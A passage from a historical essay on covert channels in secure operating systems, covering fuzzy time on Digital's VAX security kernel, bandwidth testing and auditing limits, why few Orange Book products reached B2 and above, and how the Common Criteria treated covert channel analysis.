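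### Timing channels and fuzzy time

The Orange Book treated storage and timing channels as separate types with different obligations. John Wray of Digital Equipment argued in 1991 that the two could not be cleanly separated. Millen recalls an awkward case, the disk-arm channel, which he credits to Schaefer. High chooses which part of a disk to read, and this determines the arm's position and direction. Low then requests a block on each side of the arm and notes which arrives first. Low needs only the order of the replies, not a clock, but that order depends on how long the arm takes to reach each block. Millen jokes that Wray called this a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or perhaps the reverse.

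Gligor agreed that storage and timing channels were not fundamentally different in theory. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the two processes synchronize by watching a clock instead of signaling each other through a shared variable. He kept the two terms only to match the Orange Book.

By the late 1980s, the fastest known channels were timing channels in hardware. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a version of the memory bus channel that sends one bit every millisecond. That is 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate the Department of Defense called high.

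Digital Equipment's developers encountered this channel in their VAX security kernel, which they intended for an A1 rating. Partitioning the bus by security level would have removed much of the benefit of having several processors, so Wei-Ming Hu of Digital instead developed fuzzy time, a set of techniques that make every clock available to a process inaccurate. Fuzzy time revived Lipner's 1975 idea of separating the time a program can measure from real time, but it did not try to hide real time completely.

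A program can use many events as a clock, such as the completion of a disk operation or the arrival of data from a terminal. The kernel therefore held back all such events and delivered them together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounded the time of day to the nearest tenth of a second. The receiver on the bus could then distinguish about 50 signals per second instead of 1,000. Each processor had its own random clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver's intervals began and ended.

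Fuzzy time reportedly took only 5 to 6 percent of processor time. Gray pointed out that this figure measured how much work the machine completed, not how long users waited for a reply. A disk request waited for one tick of the fuzzy clock before it left and another before the answer came back, which could noticeably slow a database. Applications that needed accurate time might be unable to use the system. Fuzzy time also used random numbers so quickly that the VAX designers had to accept a lower-quality source, and a spy who could predict the numbers would recover much of the timing accuracy that fuzzy time removed.

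Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the bus channel to less than 10 bits per second. Gray learned from Hu and Wray that their team had obtained this figure by writing a sender and a receiver and measuring how fast they could pass data. The evaluation required the channel's maximum rate, but such an experiment gives only a lower bound on it, because a better-designed pair of programs might go faster.

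Gray tried to calculate the capacity but could not, and the problem remained open. The effect of each signal depends on when the last tick occurred, so the calculation has to cover whole sequences of signals. High can send a 0 or a 1 in each millisecond, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a tenth of a second.

Trostle (1993) instead modelled a fuzzy-time system and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second for an average interval of 20 milliseconds. This makes the figure of 10 look unsafe as an upper limit for the whole system, though it does not directly contradict Hu's measurement, because the model may describe a different way of using the machine. Trostle recommended changes to the scheduler, among other countermeasures.

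Gray proposed an alternative for the bus, whose controllers would switch at random between a secure mode and a faster, insecure one. Processes could keep accurate clocks, and designers could calculate exactly how much channel capacity they would remove for a given loss of performance. Keeping the controllers permanently in secure mode would close the channel. Gray's method required hardware changes, whereas Hu's kernel could impose fuzzy time in software. Cloud computing later renewed interest in Hu's approach. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham reconsidered it in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (2011) for machines whose customers share processor caches.

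### Testing a countermeasure

Before adding a countermeasure, vendors only had to estimate a channel's bandwidth. Afterward, they had to run the channel and measure its bandwidth for the tests required at B2 and above.

In a sample test of the directory channel in Secure Xenix, the sender transmitted the eight bits of the letter "c", using four directories so that the two processes had to switch only once for every four bits. The developers predicted 2.8 bits per second without the delay on failed removals and 0.566 with it. The measured rate was 0.5, so the channel passed.

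The letter "c" contains four 0s and four 1s. The capacity of 0.744 means that a spy could exceed the predicted rate by choosing a code with more 0s. The test showed that the delay was in place and had roughly the expected effect but, like Hu's experiment, it could not rule out that someone would do better.

Vendors also could not test every way of using every channel. Any call that alters a variable can be paired with any call that reveals it, so testing every pair on a Unix-like system would have required about 3,000 test programs. The practical solution was to test one pair for each channel and examine the code to show that the delay or random choice also affected the other pairs.

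### Why auditing was a weak safeguard

The Orange Book relied on auditing for channels that remained open. In principle, spies would avoid a channel if they knew administrators would catch them. Gligor thought auditing was a weaker deterrent because it could be left off.

A site that turned on auditing would collect records of ordinary activity. A process that opens a file may be sending a bit, receiving one or just opening the file, and the audit record is the same in each case. Standard records listed the process, the object, their security levels, the type of event and whether it succeeded, but not the internal variable that carried the signal. An error such as "table full" might reveal that variable, but a successful call usually did not.

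A careful spy could exploit this ambiguity. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, explains that `creat` checks for inode space first, then for a lock on the file, and finally for room in the file table. A file-table error therefore also reveals that the first two checks succeeded, so the process that receives it has read two further variables, although the audit record shows only the file-table error. Gligor describes how spies could spread a message over several channels this way, so that each appeared to carry only a constant string of 0s or 1s, which an auditor would dismiss as noise.

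Shieh and Gligor had proposed remedies in 1990 that included recording the channel variables themselves. Even a perfect record would not show what had leaked, because the sender could encrypt the message first. Auditing was impractical for some timing channels. On the memory bus, for example, the sender uses ordinary processor instructions, and the operating system cannot record each one.

Gligor expected an auditor to identify the use of a noiseless channel, such as the directory channel, more reliably than the use of a noisy one. A spy might therefore prefer a noisy channel, accepting some errors to lower the risk of detection. In that case, the channel with the highest bandwidth would not be the most dangerous.

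Little public evidence showed whether anyone used covert channels in practice. Millen says the question went unanswered for years because it was so sensitive. When someone at a workshop in the late 1990s or shortly before asked Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, whether any malicious party had tried to exploit a covert channel, he said only "Yes," according to Millen.

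### Faster machines and combined channels

A bandwidth figure applied only to the machine on which the vendor had measured it, but the thresholds did not change with the hardware. If every operation in the inode table example took half as long, the capacity would double to about 95 bits per second. On a machine ten times as fast, with the same software and access rules, it would be 476, far above the limit of 100.

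Delays slowed this growth, because a two-second pause lasts just as long on a faster machine. With such a pause on failed attempts, the tenfold increase in speed would raise the capacity of the inode channel only from about 2.5 to 3.8 bits per second. In 1999, Millen found it hard to regard 100 bits per second as high when nearly unavoidable hardware channels could carry thousands. He also thought the lower threshold of 1 bit per second would do little to reassure the owner of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak at that rate in under nine minutes.

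The guideline also applied to each channel separately, whereas a spy could use several at once. One method is to set several variables before handing control to the receiver, which spreads the time spent switching processes over more bits. Gligor suggested approximating this effect by setting the switching time to zero. In the simple formula, this raises the inode table channel's rate from 47 to 66 bits per second. On a machine with several processors, pairs of senders and receivers can also work in parallel, which adds their rates together. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second, each acceptable under the guideline, could together carry up to 18 bits per second.

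A single call sometimes gives access to more than one channel. A call to `creat`, for example, can succeed or return an error from one of the three checks. If all four outcomes take the same time, each call can convey log₂ 4 = 2 bits, twice as much as any of the variables alone. Shieh also pointed out that Millen's graphs do not fit event-count channels, because a sender can change a counter by any amount and the channel has no small, fixed set of states. A sender who creates from zero to seven processes before each reading can convey three bits at once, though the extra processes take time to create.

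Neither the Orange Book's requirements nor its guideline called for vendors to consider such combinations, but Gligor recommended that they do so. He thought this was especially important for the officials who analyzed the threat at a particular site, who had to know how much could leak from the whole system.

### Short secrets

Capacity is the maximum rate at which a channel can leak data if it runs indefinitely, but a spy may need only a few bits. Gligor noted that some channels transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear. Their long-run rate is zero, but they may still leak enough to matter.

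In 1994, Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang of the Naval Research Laboratory addressed this problem by proposing a small message criterion for judging whether a short secret can get out at all. The criterion considers the length of the message, the time it takes to leak and how accurately it arrives.

Capacity can mislead, because a channel with zero capacity can still leak a key. Suppose the first bit takes one second to send, the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. Sending n bits then takes n(n + 1)/2 seconds, an average rate of 2/(n + 1) bits per second. That rate approaches zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero. But a 64-bit key takes only 64 × 65 ÷ 2 = 2,080 seconds to send, or about 35 minutes. If the key remains in use for an eight-hour session, the spy has it for more than seven hours. Under the 1985 guideline, a vendor who correctly reported a capacity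 of zero would have had no reason to close, slow or audit the channel.

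## Why few products reached the classes that required the analysis, 1987–1999

The National Computer Security Center expected vendors to work their way up the Orange Book's classes. They would get an existing product rated at C2, then add labels for B1, which the center's staff called "training wheels" for mandatory access control, and then build systems for B2 and above. Most vendors stopped before they reached the classes that required covert channel analysis. The following table combines Lipner's yearly totals of completed evaluations with his description of the products that had ratings by 1990:

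| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. The number of products was smaller, because vendors sometimes submitted several versions of the same product. By 1990, only Multics, SCOMP and a secure local network had such ratings.

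Lipner writes that products at B2 and above disappeared as the center turned its attention to C2, and that there were "no new starts" on systems aimed at the higher classes. By his figures, 12 of the 15 evaluations at those classes ended after 1990, which is consistent with his account because a rating could come many years after a project began. Blacker, for example, started in 1984 and was rated in 1991. Several of the later ratings went to new versions of SCOMP, and two went to Secure Xenix, which IBM had developed in the mid-1980s.

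Those two product lines do not account for all the later ratings. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) names two other products that completed A1 evaluations, Gemini's GEMSOS and Boeing's MLS LAN, a multilevel local network. Their completion dates do not show when development began. LOCK, which aimed to meet or exceed A1, began as late as 1987, but under a government contract. Lipner's claim is therefore plausible for the large computer manufacturers but unproven for the market as a whole.

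### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment came closer than any other large manufacturer to selling a general-purpose A1 system, but decided not to. Like KVM/370, its VAX security kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer. Karger, Zurko and colleagues write in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the developers wanted to meet the A1 requirements while letting customers keep using Digital's standard operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, and their existing applications. This would have removed a common objection to A1 products. Smith describes most of them as costly, special-purpose systems that did not support familiar programming interfaces.

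Digital conceived the project in 1981 and completed a favorable feasibility study the next year. A research prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. The tests went well, and MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the developers were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating, even though they had never completed its formal specification.

By then the VAX models for which the developers had designed the kernel were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, they had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in a building, and potential customers complained. Lipner, the manager responsible, later said that Digital was ready to offer a time-sharing system in "a world that had largely moved to work stations". The company had plans to deal with these shortcomings but was not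 convinced that sales would repay the cost.

Export rules shrank the market further. The State Department controlled operating systems at B3 and A1 so strictly that Digital expected to have trouble selling even to close NATO allies. Some of the kernel's developers thought there were enough potential buyers anyway. Lipner disagreed, and Digital canceled the project in 1990. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that "canceling the project was a better business decision than shipping the product" and losing money on it.

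Smith says that the kernel ended up in a commercial computer, the VAX 8800. MacKenzie and Pottinger say that Digital never brought it to market, and their account is more credible because they had an explanation from the manager who made the decision. In *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) returned to the design for lessons on access control, layering, minimization and assurance.

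None of Lipner's reasons for the cancellation mentions covert channels. Covert channels may have contributed indirectly, since the developers had to invent fuzzy time to slow the memory bus channel, and any work that delayed the kernel gave its hardware more time to age. But the formal specification, programming and testing also took time, and his reasons do not show how much each contributed.

### Secure Xenix and SCOMP as products

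IBM built Secure Xenix for its personal computers, not an aging mainframe, but was still not convinced that there was a business in B2 systems. Lipner reports that IBM gave Secure Xenix to Trusted Information Systems instead of continuing to market it. Stephen Walker, who had led the Defense Department's turn to commercial products, had founded this consulting company. It took the system through its two B2 evaluations.

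Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it decided to rework the system for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract "at best" about 5 percent more customers than a B3 rating, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Honeywell therefore stopped its formal work and aimed for B3. A later version stayed on the market longer than nearly all its competitors, and the defense company BAE Systems still sold it in 2014 under the name STOP-OS.

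### A market that kept shrinking

The Defense Department relied on commercial vendors, which could work only if enough customers wanted the same product. Banks took security seriously but worried more about unauthorized changes to their records than about disclosure, and they had no equivalent of the military's clearances and classifications. Civilian agencies did not believe they faced the same threat as the military. The discretionary controls of the C classes were enough for most of these customers.

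That left the military and intelligence agencies as buyers, and they often chose other products. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Development and evaluation took so long that a secure product was expensive and out of date by the time it went on sale, so buyers preferred newer, cheaper and less secure alternatives. Vendors then had to recover their costs from fewer customers, which raised the price of each copy. Defense budget cuts at the end of the Cold War made these prices even harder to justify.

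One participant recalled that requests for proposals would imply a need for strong security, but officials would later waive or weaken the requirement. A vendor that had spent years on a B2 or A1 product could then lose the contract to a company that had done none of that work. The agencies' stated needs therefore did not reliably predict how many copies they would buy.

### Purchasing rules and "C2 by '92"

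Schell had defended the Orange Book's ranked classes by arguing that purchasing officers could simply ask for a given rating or better. Schaefer recounts that when the Air Force tried to specify a B2 operating system or an equivalent, Multics was the only product on the list that qualified. The purchasing officer concluded that no other vendor could comply in time, declared the requirement anticompetitive and refused to allow it, which protected vendors that had not sought a high rating.

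Other customers asked for a higher class than they needed. Many contracts specified an A1 product for a closed site where every user had clearance for almost all the information on the machine. Schaefer thought B1 would have been enough for these customers, who wanted the best available, and his colleagues had to talk them into lower classes. One customer, wanting a system that would not become obsolete, demanded A2 in its contract, although the drafters had dropped that class. These demands may have made the market for A1 look larger than it was and encouraged vendors to begin projects that they later abandoned.

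In 1987 a government committee issued a firmer rule, requiring agencies that processed national security information to use systems of at least class C2. The center promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the policy succeeded largely by default. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, so an agency would have struggled to buy an unevaluated commercial system.

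The policy set a minimum, so agencies could still require B2. But it let vendors satisfy most government customers without covert channel analysis or even labels. Lipner suggests that the center may have adopted the slogan "C2 by '92" because few products had reached the higher classes, or because few products had been evaluated at all. If so, the policy was a response to the weak market for high assurance as well as a possible cause of its further decline.

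The department's advice could have supported B2. Smith notes that its guidance on deploying secure systems did not recommend B1 for multilevel use, yet most vendors of multilevel products aimed for B1. Customers evidently bought enough B1 systems to make this worthwhile, although nobody had searched them for covert channels.

Practitioners disagree about what the C2 policy achieved. Daniel Faigin, a specialist in security evaluation, credits it with strengthening Windows NT, on which later versions of Windows are based. In a reply to Faigin (2013), *Musings on a Book of Orange*, another veteran of the period writes that the policy had no effect on the assurance customers received from evaluated products. Both can be right, because C2 required security features but relatively little evidence that they worked.

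### Disputes over what the words meant

Vendors who had followed the Orange Book's development thought they knew what their products needed to pass. IBM was among the first to be surprised. The 1982 draft had named IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 the center rated it C1. Lipner attributes the result to IBM's refusal to guarantee that a new file would contain no data from deleted ones, which its engineers thought would hurt performance. Schaefer remembers a different reason, that IBM let customers turn off auditing to make their systems faster.

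Other disputes arose from the wording of the criteria. C2 required control over access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether these included the channels programs use to exchange messages. They also disagreed about how far auditing should cover operators with physical access to the machine. From 1985, they could discuss such questions in an online forum on the center's Multics system, where they made more than 2,500 entries over fifteen years. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

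The center's written interpretations settled some of these questions, but Schaefer recalls that they always seemed to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". It affected products already under evaluation, so vendors could not be sure what the work would cost even after it had begun. Some vendors ended their projects because the hardware became obsolete while they waited. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required few. Vendors then hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

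According to Schaefer, KVM/370 met A1's requirements for architecture and formal verification but would have received a D. Its security kernel kept the virtual machines apart but could not identify which of several people was using a shared virtual machine, so the system fell short of basic requirements for access control and individual accountability at C1 and C2.

The evidence that these disputes did harm comes mainly from people who were frustrated by them, and the vendors among them had an interest in blaming the evaluators. But Schaefer, who was the center's chief scientist, also concluded that its slow and overcautious process had driven vendors away. Most of the recorded examples concern access controls, auditing and documentation, so the center's habits would have made evaluation unpredictable even without the Orange Book's covert channel requirements.

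### Ratings that applied to old versions

A rating covered the version the evaluators had examined. By the time they finished, the vendor was often selling a version several maintenance releases newer. A customer could install the rated version and do without the latest corrections and features, or install the current one and lose the rating's assurance.

The center eventually set up a Ratings Maintenance Program, which let vendors update a product without a complete new evaluation. It applied only to the lower classes. Schaefer says that while he was there, the center could not agree on how to extend the program to B2 and above.

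Covert channel analysis was probably one of the obstacles, although Schaefer does not say so. A vendor that released a new version every year could not repeat a search as large as the one for Secure Xenix each time unless it could reuse most of the earlier analysis.

### Labels that got in the way

Vendors might have accepted these costs if the systems had been popular with users. Mandatory controls reportedly worked well at the Air Force Data Services Center, where programmers with Secret clearances developed models for analysts to run on Top Secret data. Each group had a settled role, and information rarely needed to move to a lower classification.

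Electronic mail was more difficult. Suppose an officer reads a Secret message about a troop movement and wants to send a clerk without a clearance an unclassified request for hotel rooms. The officer can decide what the clerk may know, but the mail program must not write to a lower level because it has read the Secret message. The officer has to start a separate session at the lower level or use a program that is exempt from this rule. According to Lipner, the Naval Research Laboratory found in the Military Message Experiment that a mail system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable and hard to use securely.

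Designers could make such a system practical by adding more trusted subjects. Lipner notes that these exceptions weakened the case for the model, because its security proof did not cover what the trusted programs did.

Schaefer could not persuade even the center's director and most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on the center's list of evaluated products. They would not use the center's Multics system, which had a B2 rating, or, later, the C2 version of Windows NT. If the center's own managers found rated products too inconvenient, the center had little chance of convincing agencies whose main work was not computer security to use them.

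Since covert channels matter only under mandatory controls, customers who rejected labels also had no reason to pay for covert channel analysis.

### From shared mainframes to personal computers

The Orange Book assumed a large computer shared by many users at terminals. During the 1980s, organizations increasingly gave people their own machines and connected them by networks. Users with separate processors and memories no longer competed for them, so they could not leak information to each other that way, although they could still share file servers and communication lines. An agency could also keep a separate network for each classification, which was expensive but required no new kind of operating system.

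Developers of secure systems had trouble keeping up with changes in computing. LOCK's designers chose text terminals because these were standard when they began in 1987, and its contractor added networking in 1992 with its own money. Networks caused problems for evaluation at the lower classes too. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that as late as 1996, the C2 rating of Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled. Slow development made these problems worse at the higher classes, since a product that took eight or nine years to build was likely to reach a different market from the one its designers had expected.

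### How much covert channel analysis added

The Orange Book's drafters knew that covert channels were among the hardest parts of B2. Schaefer recalls that they put a new requirement for access lists into B3 rather than B2, partly because B2 vendors already had to deal with covert channels and resistance to penetration. When the department was considering the book as a formal standard, he and his colleagues repeatedly had to argue to officials from other agencies that fast channels should be closed. Some agencies wanted to make all the criteria optional because nobody had "validated" the threat.

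The evaluation counts are consistent with covert channel analysis having discouraged vendors. B1, which did not require the analysis, attracted 28 evaluations, nearly twice as many as all the higher classes together. But a vendor moving from B1 to B2 also had to write a formal model of its security policy, reorganize the trusted computing base (TCB) and provide much more documentation, so the counts cannot show which of these requirements vendors were trying to avoid.

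Commercial customers disliked the labels themselves. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that these customers would not use mandatory controls. If covert channel analysis had been the main obstacle, ordinary companies should have adopted B1 systems, which had mandatory controls but did not require the analysis.

Honeywell's decision to move SCOMP from A1 to B3 also suggests that formal proof was a bigger burden than the search for covert channels. At B3, the company avoided the formal work but still had to search for channels and measure them. Honeywell apparently thought the search was worthwhile for its remaining customers, although it may have been able to reuse much of its earlier analysis.

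The most detailed cost figures come from LOCK. Its contractor had to record labor hours under government rules, and Smith later sorted them by activity:

| Work on LOCK's TCB | Labor hours |
|---|---|
| Design, programming and testing of components | 64,448 |
| Formal specifications and the supporting lemmas for proofs | 21,635 |
| Matching the specifications to the code | 9,217 |
| Formal verification | 6,729 |

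The three kinds of formal work took 37,581 hours and added 58 percent to the cost of the TCB software. Together with special assurance work on the encryption equipment, they added 26 percent to the cost of the whole software project. None of these figures separates out the cost of covert channel analysis. If all the verification work is counted as covert channel analysis, the analysis added about 10 percent to the cost of the TCB software. The actual cost could have been higher, because the analysis also relied on the specifications. Dropping the analysis might have saved less than 10 percent, because LOCK's noninterference proof also covered ordinary access and A1 required a security proof in any case.

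LOCK also suggests that high assurance did not always make computers slow. The government wanted it to reach at least 80 percent of the speed of a comparable Unix system, and it reached about 97 percent, helped by an additional processor for security decisions.

LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. Honeywell had spun off the team in 1989 as Secure Computing Corporation, and the new company could not risk evaluators demanding expensive changes to documents that government reviewers had already seen. Smith's figures therefore exclude the cost of evaluation, which may have deterred vendors as much as the technical work did.

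On this evidence, covert channel analysis made a difficult business harder, but it was probably not the main reason the business failed. Without it, some products would have been cheaper and might have appeared sooner. But their vendors would still have faced customers who disliked labels, agencies that waived their own requirements, and evaluators who changed their interpretations.

### Bad idea or missing buyers?

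Lipner concluded that the Orange Book had diverted researchers and vendors into "blind alleys", including mandatory security and formal models of it. He thought the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and that neither it nor commercial customers valued the changes the book required. In his view, the program made vendors more aware of security, but its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits. His judgment is worth taking seriously because he had worked on the problem since the early 1970s and then had to decide whether an A1 product could pay for itself.

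Others who had shaped the program thought its principles were right. Schaefer regretted that a generation later essentially no commercial systems in use had protection equal to that of Multics at B2 or GEMSOS at A1. He still preferred the Orange Book's fixed classes to the criteria that replaced it, and blamed the failure largely on vague wording, inexperienced evaluators and delays. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) argued that Multics had been more secure than the systems in use when they wrote, although an early assessment had found significant vulnerabilities in it.

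Karger and Schell's comparison could be correct without undermining Lipner's conclusion, because a system can protect secrets better than its rivals and still be too inconvenient for most of its intended users. Anyone who argues that the government simply failed to buy sound products also has to explain the Navy's experiment, in which the difficulty was the security model and not the price. The argument is more persuasive for settings like the Air Force's data center, where the controls suited the work.

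Lipner's verdict on formal models as a way of finding flaws seems too harsh. In LOCK's critical security mechanisms, formal work uncovered 68 percent of the security flaws that the developers detected. But in the program for the Standard Mail Guard, a LOCK-based product that controls messages between networks of different classifications, only 14 percent of all detected flaws were of a kind that formal methods could find. Smith explains that nobody had to describe performance or availability formally, so the proofs could not reveal problems with them. The methods worked well on the properties that developers had modeled, but those properties were a small part of what customers needed.

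The model could also be a poor guide to security. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by reducing every label to the lowest level. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this system, even though it would give away every secret. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that specialists disagreed about whether the example refuted the model. At the least, it showed that developers could not rely on the theorem without restricting how labels change.

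Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release* draws a narrower lesson from the Orange Book, recommending special-purpose devices designed together with their applications instead of a general-purpose operating system meant to make every application secure. The Standard Mail Guard fits this description. Its development after LOCK cost about another $9 million, and the first one went into service in 1994. It had no Orange Book rating, so Secure Computing gave customers LOCK's specifications, proofs and covert channel analysis directly. Military sites used these documents, along with extensive outside testing, to decide whether the guard could handle their classified mail.

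## The requirement under the Common Criteria, 1991–2006

While American vendors were giving up on the higher Orange Book classes, European governments were writing criteria that let a vendor choose its security features and its level of evidence separately. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, in 1991. The vendor wrote a security target, a document describing what its product was supposed to do. It then chose one of six levels, E1 to E6, which determined how closely evaluators would examine the design and code. The evaluators also judged whether the features suited the threats and whether the product had weaknesses attackers could exploit.

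ITSEC defined covert channels but did not require a search for them at any of its six levels. Evaluators could consider them when looking for exploitable weaknesses. Level E4, combined with a set of features modeled on B2, was the nearest equivalent of a B2 rating, but it lacked B2's explicit requirement to search for covert channels and measure them.

The United States moved in the same direction in December 1992, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the National Bureau of Standards) issued draft Federal Criteria to replace the Orange Book. The draft introduced the protection profile, a reusable set of requirements that a group of buyers could write for one type of product. Covert channel analysis was one of the assurance components that a profile's writers could choose. Anne-Marie Claybrook had proposed a similar menu before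 the Orange Book, when Schell insisted on fixed classes.

The two American agencies and their European and Canadian counterparts then combined their criteria. Version 2.0 of the Common Criteria appeared in May 1998, and version 2.1 became an international standard the next year. The functional requirements describe what a product does, such as enforcing labels or keeping an audit record, while the assurance requirements describe the evidence the developer supplies and the checks the evaluator makes. The criteria group the assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Specialists commonly treated EAL5, EAL6 and EAL7 as rough counterparts of B2, B3 and A1.

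### What developers and evaluators had to do

In Common Criteria (1999), the text of version 2.1, covert channel analysis is a family of three assurance components with the code AVA_CCA. The components differ in the rigor of the search:

| Component | Search | Additional evidence | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_CCA.1 | Informal | None | EAL5 |
| AVA_CCA.2 | Systematic, meaning structured and repeatable | Evidence that the method is systematic | EAL6 and EAL7 |
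| AVA_CCA.3 | Exhaustive | Evidence that the search plan covers every possible way of looking for channels | None |

All three components required the developer to search for channels that violated the product's information flow policies. These are rules about where information may go, such as the ban on writing down. The developer then had to document:

- each channel it found, with an estimate of its capacity;
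- the search procedure and the information needed to carry it out;
- every assumption behind the analysis, such as the processor's speed or the size of the memory and cache;
- the method of estimating capacity, which had to assume the worst case;
- the worst-case scenario for exploiting each channel.

Gligor had recommended much of this in his 1993 handbook, but Orange Book vendors did not have to follow his advice. The record of assumptions was especially useful because capacity figures soon go out of date as hardware gets faster. A customer with a newer machine could at least find out which assumptions no longer held.

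AVA_CCA also depended on other components that gave the evaluator the product's complete implementation, including its source code. The analysis could therefore cover internal variables missing from a manual or top-level specification, although the text did not require the developer to search every line of code.

The evaluator had to check that the documentation was complete and the results consistent with the product's functional requirements. They also tested selected parts of the analysis, such as a capacity estimate or an exploitation scenario, but did not have to reproduce all of it.

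The Orange Book required B2 vendors to look only for storage channels, whereas at EAL5 AVA_CCA covered any "unintended signalling channels" and so included timing channels from the start. At the highest level, however, the new criteria were weaker. Class A1 had required formal methods in the search for covert channels. EAL7 required only the same systematic search as EAL6, even though an EAL7 developer had to write a formal specification that a flow tool might have analyzed. The requirement to use formal methods in the search had therefore disappeared by 1999, seven years before AVA_CCA itself did.

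The wording also left much to the evaluator's judgment. The stated objective of AVA_CCA.1 was to find "covert channels that are identifiable" through an informal search. If someone later discovered another channel, the developer could reply that an informal search would not have identified it.

Hardware could still fall outside the analysis, because the vendor decided where the evaluated product ended. According to the Common Criteria, the implementation of a software-only product may consist of only source and object code. Its developer had to state its assumptions about the processor and the cache but did not have to supply the design of the memory bus, through which two programs might signal to each other.

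### Limits that the vendor wrote

AVA_CCA required a developer to find and measure channels. The duty to do something about them belonged to the functional requirements, in a family called FDP_IFF. Its first two components contain the ordinary rules of an information flow policy, including rules based on ordered labels like those of Bell and LaPadula. The other four concern "illicit information flows", the standard's term for covert channels. In version 2.3, Common Criteria (2005), they read in outline as follows:

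| Component | What the product must do | Analysis required |
|---|---|---|
| FDP_IFF.3 | Limit the capacity of certain types of illicit flow to a stated maximum | AVA_CCA.1 |
| FDP_IFF.4 | Limit some types as in FDP_IFF.3, and prevent others entirely | AVA_CCA.1 |
| FDP_IFF.5 | Ensure that no illicit flow can get around a named policy | AVA_CCA.3 |
| FDP_IFF.6 | Monitor certain types of illicit flow when they exceed a stated capacity | AVA_CCA.1 |

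The standard leaves the types of flow and the maximum capacity blank, to be filled in by the writer of the protection profile or security target. It includes no suggested figures, and so has no equivalent of the Orange Book's thresholds of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second.

The inode table channel described earlier had a capacity of about 47.6 bits per second. A vendor who filled in the blank in FDP_IFF.3 with "50 bits per second" would comply without changing anything, and a 64-bit key could leak in little more than a second. A vendor who wrote "1 bit per second" would have to delay each failed attempt to open a file by about 6.3 seconds. Both products would satisfy the same component, and a customer would have to read the security targets to see the difference. The customer would also have to check whether the limit applied to each channel or to all of them together, because the standard's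 wording allows either.

There was a good argument for leaving the limit open. Gligor had shown that a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable in one system while 0.1 was too fast in another. Buyers who knew their own threats could now write a suitable limit into a protection profile. But a vendor could also write a security target without a profile, and then had a strong incentive to choose a limit its product already met.

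The vendor could also leave out all four components. It would still have to find and document its channels if its assurance level included AVA_CCA, but no functional requirement would specify how far it had to reduce them. An evaluator would have found it hard to argue that a fast channel defeated the policy itself, because the standard put illicit flows in separate components on the grounds that they were largely independent of the policy's other rules.

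Auditing became optional in a similar way. If a security target called for sufficiently detailed audit records, the product had to be able to record the use of known channels. For FDP_IFF.6, the standard suggested letting administrators turn monitoring off or change the channel capacity at which monitoring began. As under the Orange Book, a site could leave the capability unused.

FDP_IFF.5, which required that a system allow no illicit information flows, depended on AVA_CCA.3, an exhaustive search for covert channels. No assurance level included that search, so even a vendor seeking EAL7 certification had to add it to claim FDP_IFF.5. Gligor held that some channels remain under any specification as long as processes share hardware, which suggests that few general-purpose systems could have truthfully claimed to meet this requirement.

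### How a product could avoid the analysis

The Orange Book required covert channel analysis for a B2 rating. Version 2 of the Common Criteria required it only when a product had both an information flow policy and an assurance level that included the AVA_CCA family. The Common Criteria stated that this family did not apply to a product without such a policy, so a vendor could reach EAL7 with no covert channel analysis if its security target contained only discretionary access control. This was reasonable in principle, because covert channels matter only under mandatory policies, but buyers could no longer tell from a high EAL alone whether anyone had looked for covert channels.

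A product with labels could avoid the analysis by stopping at EAL4. Vendors could not claim EAL5 "minus" a component, but they could add components to a lower level. An EAL4 vendor who wanted to promise a limit on a channel under FDP_IFF.3 would normally have had to add AVA_CCA.1, which required the complete implementation, whereas EAL4 required only part of it. The vendor would thus take on some of the most demanding parts of EAL5 but still receive an EAL4 certificate, which a competitor who promised nothing about covert channels could get without this work.

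The standard's description of the levels encouraged vendors to stop at EAL4, which it called the highest level "likely to be economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line". A developer aiming for EAL5 would probably have to plan for it from the beginning. The standard predicted that EAL5 would not add much to the cost of rigorous ordinary development. The experience of Digital Equipment and Honeywell gave vendors little reason to rely on that prediction, although those companies had aimed at A1, a much harder target.

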